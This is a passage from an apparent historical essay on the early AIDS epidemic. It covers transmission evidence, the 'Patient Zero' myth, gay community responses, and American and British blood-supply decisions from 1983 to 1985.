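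Arye Rubinstein's paper in the same issue of the journal, *Acquired immunodeficiency with reversed T4/T8 ratios in infants* (1983), offered a better explanation. It described seven children, three of whose mothers had a similar immune deficiency, and suggested that the infection had passed from mother to child in the womb or around birth. According to the journalist Randy Shilts, whose account Econlib quotes, the journal's editor first crossed out the section on infection in the womb, and Fauci wrote his editorial without reading Rubinstein's paper. Shilts was a severe critic of Fauci, and he presents Rubinstein as simply right. Rubinstein was right about the route of transmission, but his paper attributed the disease to the Epstein-Barr virus, a common herpesvirus that does not cause AIDS.

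The CDC had already proposed the previous December that mothers might transmit the disease to their children, in a report to which both Oleske and Rubinstein contributed cases. With what was known at the time, the press office could have improved its release by adding a sentence explaining that all the children came from families at risk and that their mothers might have infected them.

By the end of June, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report was describing patients who had been evicted and fired. Two nurses in San Jose had resigned rather than treat a man with AIDS. Utility workers in San Diego refused resuscitation training because it meant sharing a practice dummy. New York's funeral directors wanted to suspend the embalming of AIDS patients, and some blood centres reported that donations had dropped by as much as 30 per cent, although nobody can catch AIDS by giving blood. Virginia Apuzzo, who ran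 the National Gay Task Force, told the programme that people were treating "AIDS" and "homosexual" almost as synonyms and driving healthy gay men from their homes.

James Curran of the CDC told viewers he was quite certain that casual contact carried "little or no risk". He based this on the roughly 1,650 reported cases and the hundreds of thousands of people who must have had casual contact with those patients. Suppose the patients had shared homes with 3,000 people who were not their sexual partners, and one in ten of those people had been infected. That would be 300 infections. Even if only one in twenty of the 300 had fallen ill so far, there would have been about 15 cases among parents, brothers, sisters and flatmates. The CDC had found no sign of such a pattern. Curran could therefore rule out easy spread at home, but not a risk of one in a hundred, which would have produced only one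 or two cases by then. Fauci was right that a long delay between infection and illness weakens the evidence from people who still seem well.

Researchers needed a blood test to settle the question, because it could show who had the virus before they became ill. In February 1986, Friedland, Saltzman and colleagues reported in *Lack of Transmission of HTLV-III/LAV Infection to Household Contacts of Patients* on 101 people, 68 of them children, who had lived with 39 patients for at least three months and were not their sexual partners. They had shared household items and close personal contact with the patients for a median of 22 months. One was infected, a five-year-old who had probably caught the virus around birth. None of the other 100 was infected, which means the true risk over such a period is unlikely to be above 3 per cent.

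*Frequent transmission of HTLV-III among spouses of patients with AIDS-related complex* supports the same conclusion by comparing members of the same families. Five spouses of patients were infected, but only one of eleven children was, a 14-month-old. If sharing a home had been enough to spread the virus, more of the children should have been infected.

By the time Friedland's results appeared, the school in Kokomo had already excluded Ryan White. Doctors in Florida had proposed another theory of casual spread, that insects explained the many cases in the small town of Belle Glade, and *LIFE* magazine ran a cover story on the idea. Curran and Jaffe recall that Kenneth Castro and his colleagues investigated the town in detail and found no support for the theory.

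### "Patient Zero"

One damaging label from the period, "Patient Zero", was attached to Gaétan Dugas, a Canadian flight attendant. He was the patient from outside California in the Los Angeles cluster study, and William Darrow of the CDC eventually linked eight early cases to him, according to MPR News' *HIV research clears name of 'Patient Zero,' Gaetan Dugas* (2016). Darrow gave the Los Angeles patients codes such as LA1 and LA2, and called Dugas "Patient O", for "outside". "I never labeled him Patient Zero," he told MPR. Colleagues misread the letter as a zero, as the historian Richard McKay explains in an account from the University of Cambridge.

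A clerical error became a national story in 1987, three years after Dugas died, when Shilts published *And the Band Played On*. Xtra's *Gaétan Dugas and the ‘AIDS Mary’ myth* lists headlines about him, including "The Man Who Gave Us AIDS" in the *New York Post* and "The Columbus of AIDS" in *National Review*.

The cluster study had never supported this, because it linked patients without showing who had infected whom. By 1987 doctors knew that most people fell ill years after infection, so a man who developed symptoms within months of meeting Dugas had probably caught the virus earlier, from someone else. Dugas looked central partly because he gave investigators the names of 72 partners, while many patients could name only a few.

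Genetic evidence later ruled out the claim that Dugas had started the epidemic. If he had brought the virus to the United States, the strains in other early patients should have descended from his. Michael Worobey's team, which also used blood samples from the 1970s to date the virus's arrival in New York, sequenced the virus from a sample Dugas gave in 1983. *1970s and ‘Patient 0’ HIV-1 genomes illuminate early HIV/AIDS history* (Worobey, Watts et al., 2016) found no biological or historical evidence that he was the first American case. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that Dugas began visiting New York's gay bars after Air Canada hired him in 1974, and that his strain was already infecting men in the city before then.

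The genetic evidence cannot show whether Dugas infected anyone or acted badly. Shilts portrayed him as a man who knew he was dangerous and went on having sex. McKay (2014) argues in *Patient Zero* that the science of 1982 and 1983 was less certain than Shilts later made it look, and that Dugas did not ignore settled facts. McKay is clearly right about 1982, when the CDC's own editors still thought that sex with a patient might only indicate a certain way of life, rather than spread the disease. After March 1983, when the agencies advised against sex with anyone known to have AIDS, a patient had less reason to doubt that sex could spread it, though there was still no proof.

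### Warnings from gay men

Gay men began organising long before the federal government gave any advice. POZ's *Boys Night Out* describes how six of them met in the writer Larry Kramer's New York apartment on 12 January 1982 to formalise a group that had first gathered the previous August. They named it Gay Men's Health Crisis. Lawrence Mass, who had reported the first rumours for the *New York Native*, was one of the six.

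The *Native* published Kramer's essay "1,112 and Counting" on 14 March 1983 (OutHistory, *Larry Kramer's "1,112 and Counting" published*), ten days after the federal advice. The title was a case count that was already out of date. Kramer wrote that gay men might have "no future on this earth" unless they became angry enough to act, and he called for volunteers for civil disobedience. He attacked officials and hospitals, and also gay men who would not support gay charities.

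Much of the essay, reprinted in Gay in the 80s' *1983. HIV/AIDS* (2015), consists of complaints that can be checked. Kramer wrote that the CDC was so short of money that it had stopped interviewing new patients, and that with each man's death it was losing information about how the disease spread. He put the cost of preparing a new questionnaire at $200,000 or more. Four weeks later Don Francis, who worked at the CDC, complained in a memorandum that lack of money had restricted its work, which makes Kramer's general charge credible. Kramer also wrote that 86 per cent of patients with serious cases died within three years. The previous September, the CDC had published a death rate of 41 per cent overall and more than 60 per cent for patients diagnosed over a year earlier, and had warned that the final figure might be far higher than 41 per cent.

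He also objected that medical journals would not publish results that were already public. One doctor at Sloan-Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had waited more than six months for a journal to print an accepted study of the drug interferon, and meanwhile could discuss the results only in general terms. Journals had reasons for checking work before doctors acted on it. Still, Curran and Jaffe note that the CDC's first bulletin on the disease came out four months before the first peer-reviewed article, which suggests how much journal publication could delay a warning.

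Accounts of the essay's effect differ. Gay in the 80s describes the response as "nothing". Gay Sonoma's *Claiming our power in the HIV-AIDS epidemic* reports that gay papers across the country ran the essay and that readers became less willing to stay quiet. Within six weeks, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *United in fear* (1983) described a community that the disease had mobilised. A former gay radio reporter in Los Angeles remembers being stunned by the essay, but also that prominent activists thought Kramer shrill and hostile to sex. Gay men had fought for years against people who called their sex lives dangerous, and now Kramer, a gay man himself, was calling them dangerous too.

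People inside the community could also be wrong about the science. The *Native* went on to champion the theory that African swine fever, a disease of pigs, caused AIDS. Readers who trusted the paper because it had warned them early had no easy way to know which of its warnings to believe.

### *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic*

Two months after Kramer told gay men to be frightened, *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic* (Callen, Berkowitz and Sonnabend, 1983) gave them practical advice. Michael Callen and Richard Berkowitz, who were both ill, wrote the 40-page pamphlet with their doctor, Joseph Sonnabend. It recommended condoms, which the federal advice had not mentioned. Berkowitz told Straube (2013), in *Safe Sex 3.0*, that this was a revolutionary idea, because men who could not cause a pregnancy had never had to think about condoms. In a review that Berkowitz reprints on his website, *The Body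 Politic*, a gay magazine in Toronto, praised the pamphlet for being about how to have sex instead of "a warning not to".

The pamphlet's theory of the cause was wrong. Sonnabend blamed an overload of old infections, especially cytomegalovirus. But the pamphlet told readers at the start that nobody knew the cause for certain and that its guidelines rested on "the particular theory" its writers held.

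The central advice worked anyway, because a condom that blocks cytomegalovirus in semen also blocks HIV. Condoms were cheap and would help under either theory, so nobody had to know which was true to see their value. But the theory could mislead a man with few partners into thinking that one unprotected night was a small risk, because it held that damage builds up over many infections. One night can be enough to cause the disease if a single virus is responsible.

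### The fight over bathhouses

Gay bathhouses, where men could have sex with several strangers in an evening, divided the same community. People who wanted them closed argued that having many partners spread the disease and that no city should license businesses that made this easy. Opponents of closure feared that police would raid gay bars next, when about half the states still had laws against sodomy. They also argued that men would have the same sex in parks and at home, where no one could give them leaflets or condoms.

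In October 1984 Mervyn Silverman, San Francisco's director of public health, ordered 14 bathhouses and sex clubs to close. The next month a judge let them reopen if they hired monitors to stop unsafe sex. New York State gave local officials the power to close such places a year later.

The public-health side of the dispute depended on how much risky sex closure would prevent rather than move elsewhere, which nobody had measured. If 30 per cent of risky sex took place in bathhouses and half of that moved elsewhere, closure would cut transmission by 15 per cent, and an epidemic that had been doubling every 12 months would double about every 14. That would be worthwhile, but it would not stop the epidemic, and the effect could easily be smaller than that of persuading men to use condoms wherever they had sex. Either position was reasonable given what people knew in 1984, but it was less reasonable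 to leave the bathhouses open without doing any prevention work in them.

### Did people change before the official campaigns?

AIDS cases lagged too far behind infections to show whether men had changed their behaviour. Gonorrhoea was a better guide, since it usually causes symptoms within days. In June 1984 the CDC reported that rectal and throat gonorrhoea among men in Manhattan had fallen by more than half between 1980 and 1983. Some men may have stopped going to clinics, which would exaggerate the fall, and part of the fall may have come before anyone had heard of AIDS. But it probably owed little to the federal government, which did not send a leaflet about AIDS to every household until 1988.

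Surveys suggest that gay men's sexual behavior did change, but unevenly. In November 1983 Leon McKusick, William Horstman and Thomas Coates asked 655 gay men in San Francisco about their sex lives in the previous month and a year earlier. Men who were single or in open relationships reported much less high-risk sex than before. Most men knew the health guidelines, but those who knew them better were no more likely to follow them. Some men may have told the researchers what they thought they ought to be doing rather than what they did. San Francisco was also unusual in having a large gay press and a city government that was already paying for AIDS education.

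People who injected drugs had no newspaper like the *Native* and no group like Gay Men's Health Crisis. Don Des Jarlais and his colleagues found evidence that some were changing their habits to avoid AIDS, though many officials assumed they would not. By the mid-1980s, more than half of a small group of methadone patients in New York said they had made such changes, and street sellers reported more demand for new needles. State law barred users from buying needles at a pharmacy without a prescription, and some sellers resealed used ones and sold them as new.

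## January 1983 to 1985: the American blood supply

Even once they knew how AIDS spread, patients who needed blood could do much less to lower their risk than gay men and people who injected drugs, because it depended on who had donated the blood. In January 1983 CDC scientists proposed two ways of turning away donors who might carry AIDS, but most blood banks adopted neither. More than 12,000 Americans caught HIV from transfusions, and over half of the country's 16,000 people with haemophilia were also infected, according to *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), an Institute of Medicine inquiry commissioned by the federal health department.

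The report's committee interviewed 76 people and reviewed more than 700 documents. It did not try to establish liability, and it warned of the danger of hindsight. The report reprints letters and memoranda from 1982 and 1983, so readers can compare what some officials said in public with what they told their colleagues.

### Two supplies of blood

Volunteers gave whole blood to non-profit blood banks, which divided it into red cells, platelets and plasma for about four million patients a year. Commercial centres paid other donors for plasma, and manufacturers pooled it to make factor concentrate. A pool might contain plasma from 1,000 to more than 20,000 donors. The two supplies overlapped because blood banks sold spare plasma to the manufacturers.

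Pooling meant that donor screening would protect transfusion patients much better than haemophilia patients. Suppose one donor in 10,000 carried the virus and every contaminated pool was infectious. A patient who received five units of blood would have a risk of about 1 in 2,000. A pool from 5,000 donors would have a 39 per cent chance of contamination, and a haemophilia patient who used 20 batches a year would almost certainly receive a contaminated one. If screening removed three-quarters of the infected donors, the transfusion patient's risk would fall by three-quarters, but the haemophilia patient would still have a 92 per cent chance of receiving a contaminated batch within a year.

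Haemophilia patients therefore needed a clotting product that had been treated to kill the virus or was made from fewer donors. The main alternative to concentrate was cryoprecipitate, a frozen clotting product that blood banks made from small numbers of donations, but it was less convenient. Patients also had good reason to fear returning to older treatments. In the early twentieth century, people with haemophilia had an average life expectancy of 27 years, according to *The tragic history of AIDS in the hemophilia population, 1982–1984* (Evatt, 2006). Concentrate let patients treat themselves at home, go to school or work, and spend far less time in hospital, though bleeding was still their main cause of death.

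The FDA regulated both supplies. The CDC could investigate and advise, but it could not order a blood bank to do anything.

### The Atlanta meeting

On 4 January 1983 more than 200 people met in Atlanta at the CDC's invitation. They came from the federal health agencies, the blood banks, the plasma industry, the National Hemophilia Foundation, the National Gay Task Force and the health departments of New York and San Francisco. Reporters came too. William Foege, the CDC's director, opened the meeting, and his assistant director Jeffrey Koplan chaired it because colleagues thought he was neutral.

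James Curran and Bruce Evatt presented the CDC's evidence. Doctors had reported five more AIDS cases in people with haemophilia since the first three in July. The baby in San Francisco had received platelets from a man who later developed AIDS. The CDC was also investigating five patients who had received blood products in the past two years and had no other known risk factor.

CDC scientists suggested that blood banks ask male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man. Because nobody could yet test for the AIDS infection itself, they also proposed a surrogate test, which would detect something that often accompanied it. The test they favoured looked for antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus, which remain in the blood long after the infection has cleared. Blood banks already tested for hepatitis B, but their test found only current infections. In the CDC's stored samples,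 90 per cent of AIDS patients had the core antibody, compared with about 5 per cent of ordinary volunteer donors.

Donald Francis, the CDC virologist who pressed hardest for the test, also tried to get agreement on a deadline or a number of transfusion cases after which the FDA's advisers would act. Russell Alexander had asked for a similar trigger during the 1976 swine flu debate, and neither man got one. Oscar Ratnoff, a prominent haemophilia specialist, thought there was already enough evidence to replace concentrate with cryoprecipitate.

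Foege's summary, which the Institute of Medicine reprints, records general agreement that blood banks should try to exclude high-risk donors, but no agreement on how. Blood banks could ask people in the risk groups not to donate, question every donor, test the blood, or combine these methods. Some participants were still not convinced that ordinary transfusions could transmit AIDS.

Two days later Francis urged the CDC to issue recommendations anyway. He wanted to turn away donors, gay or straight, who had averaged more than two new partners a month for two years, and anyone who had had sex with such a person. He would also have excluded drug users, people who had lived in Haiti in the past five years and anyone with the core antibody. He estimated that these rules would exclude more than three-quarters of infected donors. An advantage of his rule about partners was that it applied to behaviour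 rather than to gay men as a group. But Gerald Sandler of the Red Cross recalled that few people at the meeting had taken the core test proposal seriously, because none of Francis's superiors had supported it.

### Why they resisted

On 13 January the three main blood-banking organisations issued a joint statement. They recommended asking donors about night sweats, weight loss and other symptoms, and about contact with AIDS patients. They called questions about sexual preference "inappropriate" and advised against routine laboratory screening.

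Blood bankers disliked asking such a personal question of someone who had volunteered to help a stranger. They also doubted that donors would answer honestly, especially at a blood drive where a man's colleagues might be standing nearby. Some feared that gay men would be offended and donate out of spite. Above all, they worried about shortages, because they expected the core test to disqualify over 5 per cent of volunteer donors and up to 20 per cent of paid ones, nearly all of whom would be free of AIDS.

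The fear of shortages was more reasonable for the test than for the questions. In an internal Red Cross memorandum of 5 February, an official named Cumming estimated that gay and bisexual men made up at most 15 per cent of donors. If they all stopped giving, the share of adults who needed to donate once a year would rise from about 9 to 11 per cent. Excluding only the men with the most partners would make almost no difference. Cumming opposed direct questions for other reasons, including privacy and doubt that they would work. He also suspected that the CDC was exaggerating AIDS because it needed "major epidemics" to justify its budget, but he thought blood banks would have to question donors within six to twelve months.

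Joseph Bove, who chaired the blood banks' committee on infections spread by transfusion, was also more worried in private than his organisation's statement suggested. He told its board on 24 January that a second child had developed AIDS after a transfusion from a donor who seemed to have the disease. He had "little doubt" that more cases would follow, and wrote that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time". Yet he was reluctant to write screening guidelines for blood banks that sold plasma, in case the public or "legal authorities" took them as an admission that blood could spread AIDS. He could honestly believe that transmission was unproven while expecting more cases, but that expectation meant he had already judged the risk serious enough for a modest precaution.

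Gay organisations objected to an official rule that treated all gay men as dangerous, when many had few partners and most were well. A blood bank's record that a man was gay could also harm him if it leaked. Some gay representatives at the meeting were willing to accept tests on donated blood, because a test would not require anyone to disclose his sexuality. Many gay men had given blood often, partly to help researchers develop a hepatitis B vaccine. *The disease detectives puzzle over methods of control*, in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, described one scientist at the meeting, Enlow, who attended as both an expert on the epidemic and a representative of gay people. He wanted safe blood, but also wanted to protect gay men from stigma.

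The concern about discrimination was well founded, but blood banks were already excluding other groups. They turned away people from Haiti, and they turned away prisoners because of their high rate of hepatitis B, even though the rate among gay men was higher. The Institute of Medicine found that nobody had given a convincing reason for treating gay men differently.

On 14 January 1983 the National Hemophilia Foundation's medical council asked manufacturers to question donors directly, to adopt a surrogate test if it proved reliable, and to stop buying plasma from places with many AIDS cases. The foundation was much more reluctant to give up concentrate. It recommended cryoprecipitate for children under four, newly diagnosed patients and people with mild haemophilia, but made no recommendation for people with severe haemophilia. This was defensible when doctors knew of eight AIDS cases among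 perhaps 13,000 patients and bleeding could kill or disable. But the foundation also received money from the manufacturers, and the Institute of Medicine concluded that this had seriously compromised its apparent independence.

### "One in a million"

In their January statement the blood banks said there were fewer than ten cases possibly linked to transfusion, although doctors gave about ten million transfusions a year. That is less than one case per million transfusions. In a second joint statement, on 22 June, they put the risk "on the order of one case per million patients transfused". They were trying to discourage patients from asking relatives to donate for them, a practice they thought would disrupt supplies without making blood safer.

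This figure was the number of people who had already fallen ill divided by a total that included people transfused the week before, so it counted everyone who still felt well as uninfected. It also averaged the risk over years when few donors had carried the virus, which understated the current risk. Doctors were likely to miss some cases, because many transfusion patients were already seriously ill and AIDS was not an obvious diagnosis in someone outside the risk groups.

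The blood banks knew about the first problem, since their January statement cited "the long incubation period" as a reason for concern, but they did not adjust the figure for it. They could have made a rough correction with the formula for hidden infections, 2^(*L*/*d*). With cases doubling every nine months, a delay of two years gives about six infections for every case, and a delay of five years gives about 100. Cumming's memorandum noted that estimates of the delay ranged from seven months to seven years. Assuming a fixed delay exaggerates the number of hidden infections, so the higher figures are only a guide. Still, a careful official in early 1983 could have said that the risk was at least several per million and might be 100 per million or more.

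The later total of over 12,000 infected recipients gives a better estimate. Suppose that nearly all of them caught the virus in the seven years before testing began in 1985, and that four million patients received blood in each year. That makes 28 million patients, so the average risk was

12,000/28,000,000 ≈ 1 in 2,300,

or about 430 per million. This is more than 400 times the June estimate. Counting units of blood instead, at 20 million a year, gives about 1 in 12,000. Both are averages over seven years and the whole country, and the risk was much lower in 1978 than in 1983. In San Francisco, later estimates put the proportion of infectious units above 1 per cent at the peak.

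Nobody could have known the 1 in 2,300 figure in 1983. The low estimate also seemed to hold up as time passed. By January 1984 the CDC had identified 31 patients who had developed AIDS after transfusions between April 1978 and May 1983. About 20 million patients had received blood in those five years, so the rate of known cases was still 1.5 per million. Transfusion cases reached 93 in November 1984 and 149 in May 1985, as people infected years earlier fell ill.

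The Institute of Medicine concluded that blood bank officials had chosen a rate low enough to justify their reluctance to act, and kept using it throughout 1983 despite growing evidence that the true risk was much higher. The January statement suggests something less deliberate, since the figure came from a real count and simple division. But the choice of what to count suited the blood banks, which had little incentive to look for a better method. The CDC did not publish a competing estimate. In late April it was still collecting outside experts' views on how to assess the risk, according to a memorandum in The Global Health Chronicles' *Blood Products Meeting* (1983).

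### Who acted earlier, and what it achieved

Alpha Therapeutic, one of the four American makers of factor concentrate, acted before the Atlanta meeting. On 17 December 1982 it told its plasma suppliers to ask every donor about travel to Haiti and injected drugs, and every male donor about sexual contact with men. It would not accept plasma collected after 26 December from anyone who had not answered. The company wrote that protecting its patients "more than offset" the loss of regular donors. Other manufacturers adopted similar screening early in 1983.

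The companies may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and to match a competitor whose product now looked safer, but they showed that collectors could ask the question. Nobody seems to have measured how many infected donors the companies turned away, and donors who needed the money had a reason to lie.

By February 1983 the Greater New York Blood Program was giving donors information about AIDS and a confidential form on which they could mark their blood for research instead of transfusion, which spared them the embarrassment of a direct question. About 1.4 per cent chose research, and medical screening excluded another 2 per cent. About 12 per cent of those who chose research had the core antibody, compared with 6 per cent of the rest, so their average risk was higher. But about 70 per cent of gay men had the antibody. If gay men accounted for the whole difference, they made up only about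 one in eleven of the donors who chose research. Many of the others may only have been cautious, and the comparison does not show how many infected donors still gave blood for transfusion.

Stanford University's blood bank began using a different surrogate test on 1 July 1983. AIDS patients had an unusually low ratio of CD4 cells to another type of white blood cell, so Stanford measured this ratio in every donation. Over two years it tested 33,831 donations and discarded 586. It kept samples and, once an HIV test became available, found the virus in about 11 of the discarded donations. Because blood banks usually divide a donation among three patients, Stanford may have spared as many as 33 people from receiving infected blood.

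Those 11 donations were about one in 3,100 of all that Stanford tested, and the true rate was higher if the test missed any. This is the best measurement of what early action achieved. Stanford's testing has limits as a model for the whole country, because the test was slow and needed expensive laboratory equipment, which Stanford already had for its research. Some blood bankers also feared that offering a test would attract men who wanted to find out whether they had AIDS. Stanford threw away 575 uninfected donations to catch the 11 infected ones, but those 575 were only 1.7 per cent of its supply.

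Irwin Memorial Blood Bank in San Francisco tried the hepatitis core test in 1983 and found the antibody in 6 per cent of donors. The result depended more on a donor's ethnic background than on whether he was gay, and the blood bank's director, Herbert Perkins, concluded that the test's benefit was unclear. Irwin still adopted the test in May 1984 to calm patients' fears.

### Was the hepatitis test worth its cost?

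The CDC said the hepatitis test would detect 90 per cent of donors with AIDS, while other researchers expected 25 to 40 per cent. The Institute of Medicine could find no account of the CDC's study published at the time. The CDC's sample came from gay men at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, who were especially likely to have had hepatitis. The lower estimates were also flawed because they came from groups such as gay men in general, most of whom did not carry the AIDS virus. A better CDC study, published in 1985, found the hepatitis antibody in 62 per cent of donors whose blood had apparently given someone AIDS.

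The value of the test also depended on the risk it was meant to reduce. Suppose that testing ten million donations a year cost $3 each, New York's estimate, and that replacing the 6 per cent that failed cost $50 a unit. The total would be $60 million. Suppose also that the test caught 40 per cent of infected donations, and that preventing one infection was worth $1 million. With four million patients a year, the test would pay for itself if the risk per patient was above

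$60 million/(0.4 × 4 million × $1 million) ≈ 38 per million.

At one per million, each infection prevented would have cost about $38 million, and the blood banks would have been right to refuse the test. At 100 per million, the test was clearly worthwhile. An official unsure which figure was right should have favoured the test if the higher one had at least a 37 per cent chance of being right. But cost estimates for whole blood went as high as $12 a donation, which would raise the break-even rate to about 94 per million. The case for the test in January 1983 was therefore reasonable but not overwhelming. It was stronger if the test also prevented some of the hepatitis that transfusions still caused, a benefit Foege had mentioned in his summary.

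The case for asking donors about their sexual history was much easier to make. Asking cost almost no money and would have removed some infected donors even if half the men lied. The main harms were the insult to gay men and the risk to their privacy, which a confidential form could have reduced.

The FDA's blood products advisers considered surrogate tests again on 15 and 16 December 1983. Dennis Donohue, who ran the agency's blood division, wanted manufacturers to use the hepatitis core test on plasma. Plasma companies had only five or six central laboratories, so they could introduce the test more easily than thousands of hospitals and blood centres could. The companies proposed a task force to study the matter for three months. According to an internal memorandum from one of them, Cutter Biological, they had agreed on the task force the night before, and its general purpose was "to provide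 a delaying tactic". The memorandum also advised Cutter to start testing as soon as it could, without telling its competitors, to gain an advantage.

The task force reported in March 1984. Most of its members opposed the hepatitis core test because it would exclude too many healthy donors, particularly from ethnic groups in which hepatitis B was common. A minority replied that it would also reduce hepatitis and the need for recalls. A month later American scientists announced that they had found the virus, and most blood banks decided to wait for a direct test. They eventually adopted the core test, but to reduce a form of hepatitis that still had no direct test. America's Blood Centers' *Hepatitis B Surface Antigen Testing Does Not Increase Safety* (2022) dates the test's voluntary use to 1987.

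### The recall decision of July 1983

In March 1983 the FDA told blood banks and plasma centres to tell people at risk not to donate, and to check donors for symptoms. It also told manufacturers not to make clotting products from the plasma of high-risk donors. Plasma centres also had to examine donors' lymph glands and record their weight at each visit. In July the plasma industry complained that blood banks supplied more than a fifth of the plasma for manufacture but did not have to make these extra checks. The complaint was self-interested but sound, because a single infected unit from a blood bank could contaminate a whole pool of plasma.

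The agency also had to decide what to do about concentrate already on the market. On 11 May Hyland Therapeutics recalled a batch after learning that one of the donors had developed AIDS. A bulletin to haemophilia patients, now kept by the Hemophilia Federation of America, called the need for the recall "not surprising". The National Hemophilia Foundation urged patients not to change their treatment because of the recall.

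The foundation's medical council wanted manufacturers to recall a batch automatically whenever a donor had confirmed or suspected AIDS. When the FDA's advisers met on 19 July, the manufacturers warned that three or four such donors could force them to withdraw the country's entire supply. Louis Aledort, the foundation's own medical director, also feared a shortage. The advisers recommended deciding each case separately, and the FDA agreed. It would consider how certain the donor's diagnosis was, when the symptoms had begun, and how a recall would affect supplies.

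The Institute of Medicine criticised the FDA for having no independent means of checking the manufacturers' claim. By a rough calculation, the warning was possible as a worst case, but only with very large pools and frequent donors whose plasma went into a different pool each time. American rules allowed people to sell plasma twice a week, so one donor might contribute to about 100 pools in a year. Commercial centres collected plasma ten million times a year, enough for 500 pools of 20,000 donations, and four donors could have affected up to 400 of them. With pools of 5,000 donations, there would have been 2,000 pools, and four donors could have reached no more than a fifth of them.

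The warning also undermined the case for leaving the batches on sale, because if four donors could force the recall of nearly all the country's concentrate, four infected donors could expose nearly every patient who used it. Yet two days after the meeting Donohue wrote that the risk from any one batch was "very, very small if it exists". He was right that patients could bleed to death if the concentrate were suddenly withdrawn. But the FDA could have recalled suspect batches while keeping enough stock for emergencies, and told patients more clearly that the remaining product might be contaminated.

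### Heat treatment and the antibody test

Manufacturers had a better remedy for haemophilia patients, which was to heat the clotting factor. By 1980 the German company Behringwerke had shown that it could do this at temperatures that killed the hepatitis B virus without ruining the product, according to CancerNetwork's *Securing International Blood Supply Against HIV*. The FDA licensed the first heat-treated concentrate in the United States in March 1983, before laboratory experiments had shown that heat also killed the agent that caused AIDS. The CDC reported that evidence in October 1984.

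The Institute of Medicine judged that American companies might have developed heat treatment before 1980, which would have prevented many HIV infections. The criticism holds even though nobody knew about AIDS then, because almost everyone who regularly used concentrate caught hepatitis. Doctors had largely come to accept hepatitis as a risk of a good treatment. Heating raised costs, and doctors worried that the altered protein might cause patients to develop antibodies that stopped it from working. Neither the doctors nor the federal agencies pressed the companies to try harder. Once the companies applied for licences, the FDA granted them quickly.

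The FDA did not order a recall of unheated concentrate when heated concentrate appeared in 1983. The benefit against AIDS was then only a reasonable guess, and there may not have been enough heated concentrate for everyone. However, heating was already known to make many viruses harmless, and a product that reduced hepatitis was worth having anyway. The reasons for leaving unheated concentrate on the market became much weaker after October 1984.

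Progress on a blood test was fast. The National Institutes of Health had a prototype in April 1984 and chose five companies to develop it in June. The FDA received the first licence application in December and licensed two tests in March 1985. The tests detected antibodies to the virus and identified 96 to 98 per cent of infected samples. They missed infections acquired in the previous six to eight weeks, before antibodies appeared. Some uninfected people also tested positive, so laboratories checked positive results with a second test. By 1995, with improved tests, the risk of HIV infection from a unit of screened blood was about 1 in 420,000.

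The test could not protect patients who had already received infected blood. Blood banks could now identify infected donors and trace the patients who had received their earlier donations, but the FDA took years to formally recommend such tracing. Until they were traced or fell ill, those patients could unknowingly infect their partners.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The Institute of Medicine concluded that regulators and blood bankers "consistently chose the least aggressive option that was justifiable". It thought the FDA could reasonably have required blood banks in January 1983 both to ask donors about sex between men and to use the hepatitis core test. It did not find that officials had acted inconsistently with their responsibilities, but it said they had chosen the course that carried the least risk for themselves.

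That finding is persuasive for the questions, because the manufacturers were already asking them and Bove had privately predicted that blood banks would probably have to exclude gay men too. It is less persuasive for the hepatitis test, since the Institute itself described the test's value as highly uncertain and criticised the CDC for not publishing its evidence. A better decision in January 1983 would have been to introduce the questions and start a quick trial of the test in the worst-affected cities. In February, Cumming proposed a similar research programme to the Red Cross that would produce its first results in six months.

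Voluntary measures also achieved more than the Institute's criticism might suggest. In the cities with the most AIDS, the risk from transfusions peaked around 1983 and fell well before the antibody test arrived. People with HIV stay infected, so the most likely explanation is that many infected donors stopped giving blood. *The HIV experience* (Katz, 2005), a presentation to federal blood-safety advisers, lists scientific uncertainty and distrust of the CDC among the reasons blood banks had relied on voluntary withdrawal. Katz worked for the blood banks' own association, but the fall in risk supports the view that the policy did some good. The fall does not show that voluntary withdrawal worked as well as direct questions would have.

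The Institute considered mistrust and rivalry between the CDC and the FDA by far the most important organisational reason for the caution. FDA officials told its committee they had doubted the scientific ability of some CDC staff, and Foege had not publicly backed his own scientists' proposals. The FDA also relied on an advisory committee that included representatives of the blood banks and manufacturers but gave patients little say. The administration was hostile to regulation, which made it harder for any agency to impose a new rule without overwhelming evidence.

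The Institute was less consistent about money. It said it could not support the hypothesis that inappropriate incentives had prevented reasonable decisions. But it also wrote that the industry had used the advisory committee to win policies that served the industry's interests at the public's expense, and it published the evidence of Cutter's delaying tactic. This evidence supports the hypothesis, at least in the case of the surrogate test in December 1983.

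The committee also thought that the swine flu affair had damaged the CDC's confidence and made other agencies more sceptical of its warnings. Its view is better evidence of this than the resemblance between the two episodes, because it had interviewed many of the people involved. But it wrote only that the affair "seems" to have had this effect, and it cited no official who gave 1976 as a reason for doubting the CDC in 1983.

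## 1982 to 1985: Britain and the phrase "no conclusive proof"

The American companies that made factor concentrate also sold it abroad, including to Britain. The National Health Service (NHS) made some concentrate from the plasma of unpaid British donors, but not enough, so hospitals imported the rest. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders in Britain caught HIV from their treatment.

British officials could read everything the CDC published, and by early 1983 the health department's own doctors thought that blood products could probably transmit AIDS. Yet for the rest of that year ministers told patients, journalists and Parliament, accurately, that there was "no conclusive proof" of it. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), written by the former judge Sir Brian Langstaff, traces how officials came to draft that statement and why a much plainer warning never reached the ministers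 who repeated it.

### From the first warning to the first denial

On 16 July 1982, the day the CDC reported three AIDS cases in men with haemophilia, Harold Gunson, the Department of Health and Social Security's adviser on transfusion, warned the department that AIDS might spread through blood. He expected publicity about American factor VIII, the type of concentrate most haemophilia patients used. Stanley Godfrey, an official, passed the warning on and wrote that the department could "defend" its own transfusion service's record, but might have to consider revoking some manufacturers' licences. John Holgate, a doctor in the medicines division, replied four days later that British blood "may not be exempt" either.

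In less than a week, officials had identified the suspect product and a possible remedy, and had noted that British donors might also carry the disease. The Infected Blood Inquiry found no record that the department discussed AIDS and blood again that year. Three foreign cases were too few to justify banning a useful medicine, but officials could have planned what to do if more appeared.

Diana Walford, the department's senior doctor for blood products, told the inquiry that by the beginning of 1983 she thought transmission through blood was likely. She called the case of the transfused baby in San Francisco "a sort of watershed". Even so, nobody briefed a minister, and a minute of 18 January recorded her view that for people with severe haemophilia the benefits of concentrate far outweighed its "possible, and as yet unproven hazards".

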